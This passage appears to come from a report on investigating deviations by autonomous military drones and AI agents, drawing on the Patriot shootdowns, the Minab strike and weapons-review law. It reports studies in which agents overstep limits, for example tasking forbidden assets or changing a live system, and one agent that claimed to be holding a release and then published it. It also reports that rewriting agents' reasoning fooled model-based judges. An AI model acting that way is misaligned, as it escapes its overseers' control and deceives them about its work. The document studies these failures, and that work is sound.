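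Weng and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it judged the same case twice with the same wording, its verdicts differed about 6 per cent of the time, and rewording did not change them any more often. The study used English policies and asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", so its results may not apply to rules of engagement with hundreds of clauses.

An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting only that reasoning, with the agents' actions unchanged, raised the rate at which two of the judges passed failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points.

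Richard and colleagues conclude that model-based judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. A review team could use one to choose which traces people should read first. Even for that, the team should first test the judge on past missions with known findings, using two wordings of the same order and leaving out the agent's reasoning. Ying and colleagues used a model only as a second check. They took the main verdict from fixed rules applied to the state of the simulation. The model gave its own verdict without seeing the first, and people resolved the disagreements.

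### The objection about initiative

Commanders value subordinates who depart from the plan when the situation changes. They may object that a strict test for deviations will penalise an agent for doing the same, and leave them with one that waits for permission while a mobile radar escapes.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical agent that reorders priorities as a battle develops. The agent may be responding to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or it may have misread her intent. The new priorities could look the same in both cases, and Richard and colleagues regard telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

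Commanders can deal with part of it by writing permission to improvise into the envelope. The order for the invented patrol could have let the planning agent task a neighbouring unit's idle drone for up to ten minutes after a new report of a radar, if it first notified that unit's watch officer. The neighbouring commander would have to agree, since nobody can delegate authority over another unit's sensors. Reviewers could then check each condition in the log, and an agent that met them all would not have deviated. A clause such as "use initiative where helpful" would not help them, because almost any action could satisfy it.

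The order can also require the agent to name the report that led it to change its priorities. Software can check that the report arrived before the change, but a person has to read the report and decide whether it supported what the agent did.

No commander can foresee every useful departure from an order. If the drone had left its box to avoid hitting a helicopter, it would still have deviated, but reviewers could record the deviation as justified. They should judge this by what the drone's sensors had detected at the time, not by the outcome. The commander can permit such manoeuvres in the next order, but she should not rewrite the old one so that the drone appears to have complied.

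## Finding the cause of a deviation

Engineers need to know why a deviation happened before they make a permanent change. Two drones can stray 140 m outside the same box for different reasons. One may have turned too late, while an enemy may have fed the other a false satellite position. Reviewers would record the same deviation for both, but a repair that kept the first drone inside the box would not help the second.

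Reviewers start by checking each possible cause listed at the review meeting against the records. If an enemy had falsified the drone's satellite position, the drone's log would not match the ground radar track. If the wind had blown the drone across the line, other aircraft nearby would have drifted the same way. The records rule out some causes at this stage. Writing the list before running any tests makes reviewers less likely to adopt the most senior person's first guess as the finding.

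### Changing one factor at a time

Engineers test each remaining possible cause by replaying the mission, or simulating the flight, with that one factor corrected and everything else unchanged. If the deviation disappears, it depended on that factor.

Engineers should start from the mission that went wrong and correct one thing, rather than start from a good mission and break one thing. Many deviations need two faults at once, so breaking only one in a good mission would cause no deviation, and the engineers would wrongly rule out both. In other cases, either of two faults is enough to cause the deviation, so correcting only one changes nothing. If no single correction works, the engineers have to try pairs.

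Reviewers also separate the event that triggered a deviation from the conditions that allowed the event to cause it. The trigger is whatever was different that day, whereas the conditions existed beforehand and will remain unless someone changes them.

In event (b) on the invented patrol, the drone began its return 29 seconds after losing its link, when the order allowed 25. The log shows that a stray packet, a delayed fragment of an earlier message, reached the drone four seconds after the link failed. The software restarted its 20-second timer whenever any packet arrived, so the timer ran out at 24 seconds. The drone then took another 5 seconds to begin its return:

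4 + 20 + 5 = 29 seconds

When engineers remove the packet from the replay, the return begins at 25 seconds, exactly on the deadline, and when they move it to 10 seconds after the loss, the return begins at 35 seconds. The packet therefore triggered the deviation. One condition that contributed was that the timer accepted any packet as proof of a working link, and another was that the design used the whole 5-second allowance. The commander used "a link" to mean a connection through which the operator could control the drone, but the programmer had counted any incoming data as a link.

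The fault that made the drone miss its deadline by four seconds could delay its return indefinitely. Each stray packet restarts the timer, so if one arrived every 19 seconds, the drone would not begin its return until they stopped. Jamming could produce these packets by accident, and an enemy who understood the timer could send them on purpose.

In event (a), the drone left the box because the boundary check fired at the line and not before it. Suppose the drone was flying straight at the edge at v = 31 metres a second, and the autopilot could pull it back at a = 3.5 metres per second squared. It would overshoot by v²/2a, or 137 m, and spend 2v/a, or 18 seconds, outside. The log shows 140 m and 18 seconds, so the late check accounts for nearly the whole excursion, and wind or bad navigation can explain little of it. The excursion was triggered by a search leg that met the edge at speed. In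 a simulation where the check fires earlier, the drone turns inside the box.

### Asking why each control failed to hold

Replaying the mission can show that the boundary check triggered too late, but not why the drone was deployed with that flaw. Investigators who stop at the faulty line of code will miss why an engineer wrote it that way, why testers passed it and why a commander accepted the drone.

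Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory) to answer this second kind of question, and described it in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of an organisation sets limits for the level below and needs feedback to know whether those limits are holding. Investigators ask why each control failed.

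*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, lists the method's nine steps and applies them. Investigators identify the hazard, the limits that should have contained it, and the people and equipment responsible for those limits. They set out the events, examine the machines and crews directly involved, and then go up one level of command at a time to find out how each level allowed the failure below it. They then look at communication across the whole structure and at changes that had raised the risk over the years, before making recommendations.

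A control can fail in four ways: the necessary action never happens, it happens too early or too late or stops too soon, an unsafe action happens, or a lower level does not carry out a correct action. The boundary check failed in the second way because it acted too late.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare tell investigators to record each person's or component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that explains them, and the flaws in its "process model", which is a controller's picture of the thing it controls. A mismatch between the picture and the thing can explain why a sensible person did something dangerous. In event (a), the programmer thought the drone should turn at the line, while the commander thought it would never cross the line. The autopilot, the navigation and the check all worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a broken part could have reported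 that nothing was wrong. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that accidents in general can result from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. As the Tornado began its descent, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

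The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British board of inquiry found the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. The board counted those rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to keep a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

The board's other findings ranged from the battery's software to the planning of the air routes. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought engineers should have limited them to the types Iraq was known to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

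The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the unencrypted identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, which left only the encrypted identification system. The battery's part of that system was working, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure for which the cockpit had no warning. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

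US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers the queries, and found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The transponder failure was probably the trigger, but if an air force repaired only its transponders, the next aircraft whose transponder failed would face the same broad criteria.

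McCarthy's analysis sets out what each level of command got wrong and, where he could work it out, what the people there believed.

| Level | Control that did not hold | What people there believed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Relied on one means of identification, with very broad criteria | The encrypted query would identify any friendly aircraft |
| Tornado crew | Aircraft did not identify itself | The equipment was working, since the switches were set correctly and no warning showed |
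| RAF air wing | Tested one identification mode on the ground and made sure of none in flight | The ground test was enough, and pilots would hear of later faults |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Let the battery operate without a data link and did not have it narrow the criteria | Possibly that the encrypted query made this safe |
| Air operations command | Set approach procedures without regard to where the Patriots were | Not established |

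The analysis finds weaknesses that a search for broken parts would miss. The battalion could have told the crew over the radio relay to narrow the criteria, and the crew could have typed in the new values by hand. McCarthy also points out that ground crews test an aircraft's codes against the set they have just loaded, so the test would not show if they had loaded the wrong set.

He worked from published summaries and interviewed nobody, so his account of the higher commands is partly inference. Investigators using CAST will also find some shortcoming at every level of almost any organisation, and the method does not rank them. The board's "what if" judgements are more useful for ranking. The board was sure that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement, and it thought a delay in firing would probably have done so. It said only that a fuller picture of the airspace would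 have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's explanation that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak evidence that the jet was a missile if they all relied on the same kind of radar and software.

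Much less is public about this case. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the released summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, implies that the batteries mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, not an anti-radiation missile. If so, narrowing the criteria that the Tornado met might not have saved White.

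The board examined Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to 1 enemy. Patriot operated largely automatically because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At 3 million observations, a misidentification rate of one in a million would still produce three mistakes on average.

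The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls: the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, air defence systems did not share information, and Patriot's automation suited a different kind of war. The identification problem had appeared many times in training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a lasting fix. It recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing the air picture better, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. Its full report is classified.

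The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended that every aircraft complete an identification check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure.

### The lorry and the operator's screen

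In event (c), the strike on the lorry, the classification was wrong and the operator was in no position to notice, as in the Tornado case. Suppose the invented lorry was carrying a folded crane whose lattice looked like a radar antenna from the drone's angle. None of the test images had included a lorry with such a load. The operator's display showed the label "radar" and the score of 0.93, but no close-up picture or second-best label.

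Engineers can alter the recorded image to find out what raised the score. If they remove the crane, the score falls from 0.93 to 0.35. If they put the crane back and change the angle of the sun, the score is 0.91. The crane caused the misclassification, and the light had little effect.

Reviewers cannot replay the operator's decision in the same way, because he now knows that the target was a lorry. But they can show the case to 40 other operators, mixed in with ordinary targets. Half of them, chosen at random, see only the label and score, and the other half also see a close-up and the second-best label. Suppose 17 of the first 20 confirm the target and only 6 of the second 20 do. If the display made no difference, a gap that large would occur about once in a thousand trials. But six operators confirmed the target even with the better display, so the display cannot fully explain the error.

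Reviewers also need to examine the higher levels. Testers had measured how often the classifier was right but had never tested it together with an operator. The commander had treated the operator's confirmation as a second check on the classifier, but it was not independent, because everything the operator knew about the object came from the classifier. Any other mistake the classifier made confidently would have got through for the same reason.

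### A limit lost in a summary

In event (d), the planning agent tasked a neighbouring unit's drone although its instructions limited it to its own unit's sensors. To find out why, reviewers need to look at the text the model was working with when it acted. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. On a long task, the software around the model makes room by replacing older text with a summary, which is called compaction. On the invented patrol, the summary kept the goal of finding the radars and the list of available drones but left out the sentence limiting the agent to its own unit's sensors.

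Ying and colleagues tested this kind of failure in *The Missing Boundary* (September 2026). They gave agents simulated office and engineering jobs and separately varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary had dropped the limits, and whether the agent had a tool that would let it break them. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed, and nobody tried to mislead it. They recorded 1,800 runs across five models and 16 kinds of job.

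The main experiment covered six of those jobs in 1,200 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the context | 0% | 55% |

Removing only the limits from a healthy agent would have caused no harm, because the agent had no tool to cross them with. Urgency mattered less, raising the rate from 49 to 61 per cent when the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available.

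The researchers then ran ten new kinds of job under the worst conditions, and agents broke their limits in 62 per cent of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30 per cent for one model to 92 per cent for another. It fell to zero when the researchers repeated those jobs with the original limits in view. For four of the jobs, they also tried a summary that kept the limits. The rate was again zero, compared with 87 per cent when the summary left the limits out.

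In one job, an operator told the agent to prepare a rollback of faulty software but not carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed, and an agent whose summary had lost the instruction changed the live system. The same model asked the owner for permission when its summary included the instruction. Ying and colleagues suggest that limits are easily lost because summaries record progress and next steps, while many limits describe what not to do.

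Their results support the explanation of event (d) but cannot establish it. The researchers deliberately wrote summaries that left out the limits, so they measured what happens once a limit is gone, not how often ordinary summarising removes one. They chose the four jobs behind the 87 per cent from those with the highest failure rates. Agents that could still read the limits broke none in the repeated jobs, but the rate in the first experiment was 9.3 per cent. A missing limit is therefore the first thing to look for, but finding one missing would not clear the agent.

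Engineers can rerun the planning agent's step. In the earlier replay, the agent tasked the neighbour's drone in 30 of 100 runs. Suppose they put the missing sentence back into the summary, change nothing else, and the agent tasks the drone in none of 100 runs. Losing the limit was then necessary for the deviation, or nearly so. In a second test, they leave the sentence out but replace the agent's login with one that covers only its own unit. The agent may still attempt the tasking, but the request fails. The deviation needed both the missing sentence and the excessive access, so the people who designed the summarising and those who issued the login both have something to explain.

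Reviewers are unlikely to find the problem in the agent's own messages. In another run by Ying and colleagues, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn. Reviewers need the summary itself, which is in the trace's memory records.

### When several agents share the work

Suppose a second agent, which monitors equipment, had told the planning agent that the neighbour's drone was "available", meaning that it had fuel and a working camera. The planning agent then treated the drone as one it could task. Neither agent's message was false, and reviewers who read the two logs separately might find nothing wrong with either.

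The shares of blame assigned to different agents need not add up to 100 percent. Ying and colleagues' table shows why, although it concerns single agents. In the worst case, the rate was 55 percent. Restoring the limits would have cut it by about 46 percentage points, and removing the forbidden action would have cut it by 55. Together these cuts come to about 101 points, more than the rate itself, because each factor did its damage only when the other was present. Two agents whose errors depend on each other would give the same result.

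Replay also becomes harder. If engineers correct the monitoring agent's message, the planning agent sends different messages, and by the third exchange the run may have little in common with the mission. Testing every combination of corrections is rarely practical. Ten agents, each either corrected or left alone, give 1,024 combinations, and running each 100 times would take 102,400 replays. Correcting the agents singly and in pairs takes 5,500 replays but would miss a failure that is prevented only when three agents are corrected together.

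Engineers can test each agent separately by giving it exactly the messages it received on the mission and checking whether its response stays within its authority. The planning agent fails this test because its limit applied whether or not the drone was available. It would pass if the monitoring agent had wrongly reported that the neighbouring commander had approved the tasking, and the order allowed the planning agent to act on such approvals. Reviewers would then investigate the monitoring agent and whoever let it report approvals without evidence.

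Freezing the messages won't expose a weakness the agents share. If both run on the same language model, one may miss the other's mistake for the same reason the other made it. Replacing one agent with a copy of the other would then change nothing, and engineers could wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. They can instead replace one agent with an agent that runs on a different model, or have a person do its part of the task.

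### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. People had selected the target beforehand, and the strike is not a known failure of an autonomous weapon. But software helped prepare the target list, and investigators have had to work out how a school came to be on it.

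The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports more than 150 deaths, including those of at least 123 children. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, of whom 120 were children and 26 were teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

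Military investigators thought within days that US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Iranian girls' school, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has published no findings from it. The account of the causes below comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Much of the later coverage repeats that account, so the newspapers carrying it are not separate sources.

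According to these officials, US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and nobody corrected the entry after the site's use changed. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

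The government wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this attack the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software for the Pentagon, cut much of that work to several minutes. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

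In CAST terms, the analyst's note was feedback that never reached the people making the decision. The note also makes it hard to treat the old imagery as the sole cause, because someone in the intelligence agencies had seen better evidence seven years earlier.

The dispute over AI is about who was supposed to notice old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag such problems, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. If the staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, and Palantir thought the staff were checking it, then nobody was, and every component could have worked as designed. Palantir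 has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that the check was feasible, but not that its absence caused the strike.

The most recent published official findings come from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. It concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report is not binding, and the US defence department has declined to comment on it. The finding concerns legal responsibility and does not settle what part the software played.

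To determine whether the database error alone put the school on the target list or Maven's recommendations also contributed, investigators would have to publish what Maven displayed about the site, including the date of the intelligence, and whether the software ranked the site or only passed it along. They could also rerun the target list twice, first with the database entry corrected, then with the old entry but without the software's recommendations. If the school dropped off the list only when the entry was corrected, the database error would be the stronger explanation. If it also dropped off when the recommendations were removed, they contributed too.

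None of this is public. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still under way. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

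## Deciding whether the system may stay in use

An investigation can take months, as the one into the Minab strike has, but a unit may want to fly the same drone again the next morning. So someone has to decide whether the system may stay in use without yet knowing why it went wrong. A commander can make that decision for her own unit. When other units run the same software, a headquarters with authority over all of them has to make it, because grounding one drone leaves the others in use.

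### The choices before the cause is known

The commander of the invented patrol could respond differently to each event:

- **Continue.** If the edge the drone crossed was there only for convenience, she could let it fly under the same limits and have somebody check its position log after every flight.
- **Restrict.** If the edge protected an air corridor, she could plan flights to stay 500 m inside it, so that another overshoot of 140 m would not reach it. After the late return, she could forbid flights where the link often drops.
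- **Suspend one function.** After the strike on the lorry, the drone could go on looking for radars with its weapon locked. The planning agent could go on proposing where to point sensors while a person sends the requests.
- **Withdraw the fleet.** She would need to ask headquarters for this if nobody could tell which function was unsafe, or if engineers could not switch that function off by itself.

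Staff can estimate how many more errors will occur if the drones stay in use while engineers look for the cause. In the earlier example of 12 platoons, drones misidentified their targets on 12 of 480 missions in a month. If the investigation takes two weeks and the platoons fly 240 missions during it, staff can expect about six more errors. Suspending drone attacks would prevent those six, but the units might then use artillery against the same targets. If the artillery hit the wrong target on 4 per cent of missions, staff could expect about ten errors instead. The commander has to compare the drone with whatever would replace it, and with not attacking at all.

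### Acting on the broadest plausible explanation

The commander also has to decide how broad a restriction should be when the evidence gives only a rough idea of the cause. Kwik argues that a reasonable commander acts on the broadest plausible explanation until she learns more. In his example, hypothetical drones attacked civilians because of a clothing pattern, but the commanders know only that the victims were local.

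Three of his platoon commanders respond reasonably. Commander A stops using the drone. Commander B orders extra surveillance and launches the drone only when no local civilians are in the area. Commander C keeps it for defence, for example to intercept a counterattack where there are no local civilians to misidentify. All three precautions would work whatever feature of the local population causes the drone's errors.

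Commander D allows flights once someone has checked that there are no local civilians in distinctive clothing. D has guessed the cause almost exactly, but Kwik still considers the decision unreasonable because D has no evidence for the guess. For all D knows, the drone could be reacting to the tools people carry or the way they gather at a well. If there were a 60 per cent chance that clothing was the cause, there would be a 40 per cent chance that D's precaution did nothing and the drone went on attacking people in ordinary clothes.

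The rule depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". In a region where nearly every civilian is local, nearly every civilian victim will be local too, whatever the cause. So the reports cannot show that the fault is related to the local population, and visiting aid workers might be in just as much danger. It would be safer for Commander B to launch the drone only when no civilians of any kind were in the area. But a commander who took every conceivable explanation seriously would always have to do what A did.

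On the morning after the invented patrol, reviewers know that the classifier gave a civilian lorry a score of 0.93 and that the operator confirmed it. They do not yet know about the folded crane. The commander has no evidence that other lorries score below 0.95, so raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would repeat D's mistake, even though it would have prevented this attack. The classifier may take any large vehicle for a radar, and the operator may be unable to detect the error from his screen. Locking the weapon would deal with both problems, as would having an analyst identify each target from a separate source. Once engineers have traced the error to the crane, the commander can consider a narrower and more permanent limit.

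### When the safest answer is suspension

Kwik's other example is the targeting adviser, whose language model favoured speed over accuracy when officers' prompts sounded urgent. The officers learn that many approved targets were civilian. Because any recommendation might be wrong, they cannot solve the problem by avoiding a particular place or group of people, as commanders B and C did. Kwik concludes that suspending the adviser would probably be the only appropriate immediate response.

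Finding the cause of a problem might not be enough to justify putting an AI adviser back into use. If engineers quickly discovered that the model was inferring urgency from the wording of prompts, the unit could tell officers to avoid abbreviations and words such as "faster". Kwik thinks it more prudent to retire the adviser and test it extensively. A model that picks up urgency may also react to anger, enthusiasm or desperation, and nobody knows what it would recommend then. The instruction would also work only if tired officers remembered a list of forbidden words when they were most rushed.

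Officers who lose the adviser will still face the same pressure and may make hurried mistakes of their own. Kwik allows for this by making his recommendation depend partly on how badly an operation needs the system. He invented both cases, so they explain the rule well but cannot show how often real commanders would have enough information to apply it.

### What reopens a legal review

A commander can restrict her own drones, but the state's legal approval of the weapon stands until its reviewers reopen it, which most rules require when somebody changes the weapon. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough for the Lieber Institute, explains that Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. It adds that if soldiers modify a fielded system in a way that substantially changes its intended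 use or expected effects, Army rules invalidate the original legal opinion and require a central Army office to write a new one.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, contains a more detailed clause. It concerns the senior review, in which high-ranking officials decide whether the Pentagon may develop and field such a weapon. This is separate from the legal review. As Kwik quotes the 2023 text, the earlier approval does not cover a variant of the weapon if changes to any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved:

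- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where the military intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures the military expects from an adversary.

Such a variant needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

This wording may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, in addition to ordering the update that Blycha and colleagues could not find.

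Other states also have rules on when to review a weapon again. The table compares these rules, using Kwik's quotations for the three European and Australian examples.

| Rule | What leads to a new review | Does discovering an old fault count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Army | A modification that substantially changes use or effects | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or countermeasures | Not if all five are as approved |
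| United Kingdom | Any change in a system's use or capability | Not by itself |
| Australia | Adaptation or modification of an existing weapon | No |
| Belgium | Relevant new information after the review | Yes, on the wording |

The directive can cover changes in a weapon's surroundings as well as in its software. Officials might have to review the drone again if the harvest put 200 lorries on a road that had carried ten when they approved it. But in Kwik's drone case, people learned of a fault that had been there since before the first flight, while the software and surroundings stayed the same. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation", and most re-review clauses don't cover it.

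A clause that requires reopening the legal review only when a system is modified can produce odd results. If reviewers discovered that stray packets may keep the hypothetical drone from ever starting its return, nobody would have to reopen the review, but somebody might have to once an engineer repaired the timer.

Belgium's wording would avoid this. Under it, the review commission must re-evaluate a weapon it has already dealt with if relevant new information becomes available. Kwik presents this as an example of states reviewing weapons during development, but the sentence he quotes isn't limited to development, so it could cover a fault discovered in combat.

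A state may have no review of the targeting adviser to reopen, because lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises people. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. A state that accepted this would find it much harder to leave such software unreviewed.

Even where a rule clearly applies, the reviewers may be too slow. At a workshop in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Soldiers might need a software update within hours. The Lieber Institute article warns that a single central office could not keep up, and suggests letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews. It also proposes that headquarters review the basic system and leave later modifications to lawyers in the theatre of war.

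These proposals would help a military that wants its weapons to recognise more targets. They would also give the decision to lawyers who work beside the commander waiting for the update. Commanders may always tighten a limit, so they can restrict a weapon after a harmful error without any of these proposals. A state could therefore let restrictions take effect at once and keep the slower central review for changes that allow a weapon to attack more targets.

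### Keeping the legal review open

Kwik would keep the legal review open for as long as the weapon is in service. Reviewers would approve the weapon provisionally, based on the information available. They would then collect data from its use without waiting for complaints, and revise their approval if necessary. Software companies and drug regulators already do something similar. Kwik doubts that the drone incidents would lead reviewers to find the weapon unlawful in itself, because the fault is so rare, but they could forbid its use in regions where people often wear such clothing. He thinks it would be reasonable to revoke approval of the targeting adviser.

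Article 36 is an awkward basis for reviewing weapons already in use. It requires a state to assess a new weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption", and a drone that has been in service for a year is normally past all of these stages. Some lawyers argue that software is still in development if it keeps changing after the military adopts it. That argument does not apply to the hypothetical drones, whose software nobody had changed. Kwik accepts that a continuing duty is hard to find in the present text, and proposes his scheme as what the law should become.

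A more serious problem with provisional approval is that it lets a military use a weapon whose worst fault may come to light only when it kills someone. Kwik does not expect to resolve this fully, but he points out that many lawyers already read Article 36 as requiring reviewers to consider only the normal use they expect at the time of the review. On that reading, an ordinary approval does not guarantee that the weapon will be lawful in every circumstance either. He also considers refusing to authorise a system the most effective precaution. Reviewers would need to remember that, because a doubtful weapon is easier to approve when they can promise to review it again later.

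States do not normally reassess the legality of a rocket system because freak weather made one rocket malfunction. Kwik wants them to treat AI differently, but the two cases are partly alike, since a state that learned that all its rockets failed in a hard frost would presumably stop firing them in those conditions. However, a software fault is present in every drone running the same version, while a misfire may come from one badly made rocket, so a single drone incident can reveal something about the whole fleet.

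This would also take a lot of work. A state would need to monitor its weapons continuously, collect the data and issue new reviews, and many states seem to do few legal reviews even before adopting a weapon. Kwik suggests requiring manufacturers to build monitoring into their products. Even then, he expects a formal review to take longer than the month in which both of his cases take place, so commanders would have to impose their own restrictions in the meantime to protect civilians.

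### Weapons that learn in use

If a drone adjusts its own software after every flight, a legal review in June covers only the drone as it was in June. By July it may be attacking in ways that no lawyer has considered. Periodic reviews in the field can solve this only if reviewers assess both what the drone does now and anything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Otherwise they may be approving behaviour that has already harmed people, which Article 36 is meant to prevent.

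Engineers therefore have to limit what the drone can learn between reviews. It might learn to approach a radar from an angle that gives its camera a clearer view. The lawyers could reasonably allow this, because it improves how the drone does a task they have already assessed. If the drone learned that radars are easier to hit when they stop in villages, it would create a new risk to civilians and need a new review. The more harm the drone could do by learning the wrong thing, the more tightly engineers should limit its learning.

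Reviewing every drone may be impractical. Each one learns from its own flights and so needs its own review. A fleet of 200 reviewed monthly would need 2,400 reviews a year, some of them in places under fire. Software could flag when a drone's behaviour had changed enough to need a lawyer's attention, but somebody would first have to set that threshold in terms the software could measure.

A state could avoid the problem by freezing the software before deployment, but Kwik points out that a frozen system cannot adapt to an enemy who changes tactics. He also thinks lawyers often overstate the danger of small adjustments, because changing individual weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in a neural network, does not fundamentally alter how the network behaves. The drones in his hypothetical kept attacking civilians even though their software never changed, so a state that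 froze its weapons' software would still need to review the weapons.

Public reports of autonomous attacks do not yet include a clear case of a weapon learning in combat. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from Ukraine in 2026. In one, a developer claimed that ten drones had found and attacked Russian soldiers after losing their link. In the other, Ukrainian commanders inferred that a Russian drone was fully autonomous because it apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator. The evidence for autonomy is weak in both cases, and neither involved a weapon adapting to what it encountered on the battlefield.

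### What the law already requires after an attack

A commander may not ignore a known fault, even if nobody reopens the legal review. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. Kwik presents his framework as good practice rather than binding law, but he considers acting on a discovered risk part of this existing duty. The US Law of War Manual likewise lists after-action assessments and investigations under feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks.

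States must also investigate suspected war crimes. The 1949 Geneva Conventions require them to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as wilfully killing people the conventions protect, and to bring them before a court. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders must report breaches to the competent authorities. These duties are narrower than a post-mission review, because prosecutors could close the case on the hypothetical strike without learning about the crane.

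In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) finds that Pentagon policy covers the development of autonomous weapons much more fully than their use. He recommends written procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks, including those that nobody suspects of being crimes. The results would go to everyone who develops the weapons, trains people on them or uses them, perhaps through a database like the one for military aviation mishaps.

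### What a later commander can be held to have foreseen

Under the law of armed conflict, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. The rule protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but a recorded finding can change how lawyers judge the next attack, because the commander may then be expected to know about it.

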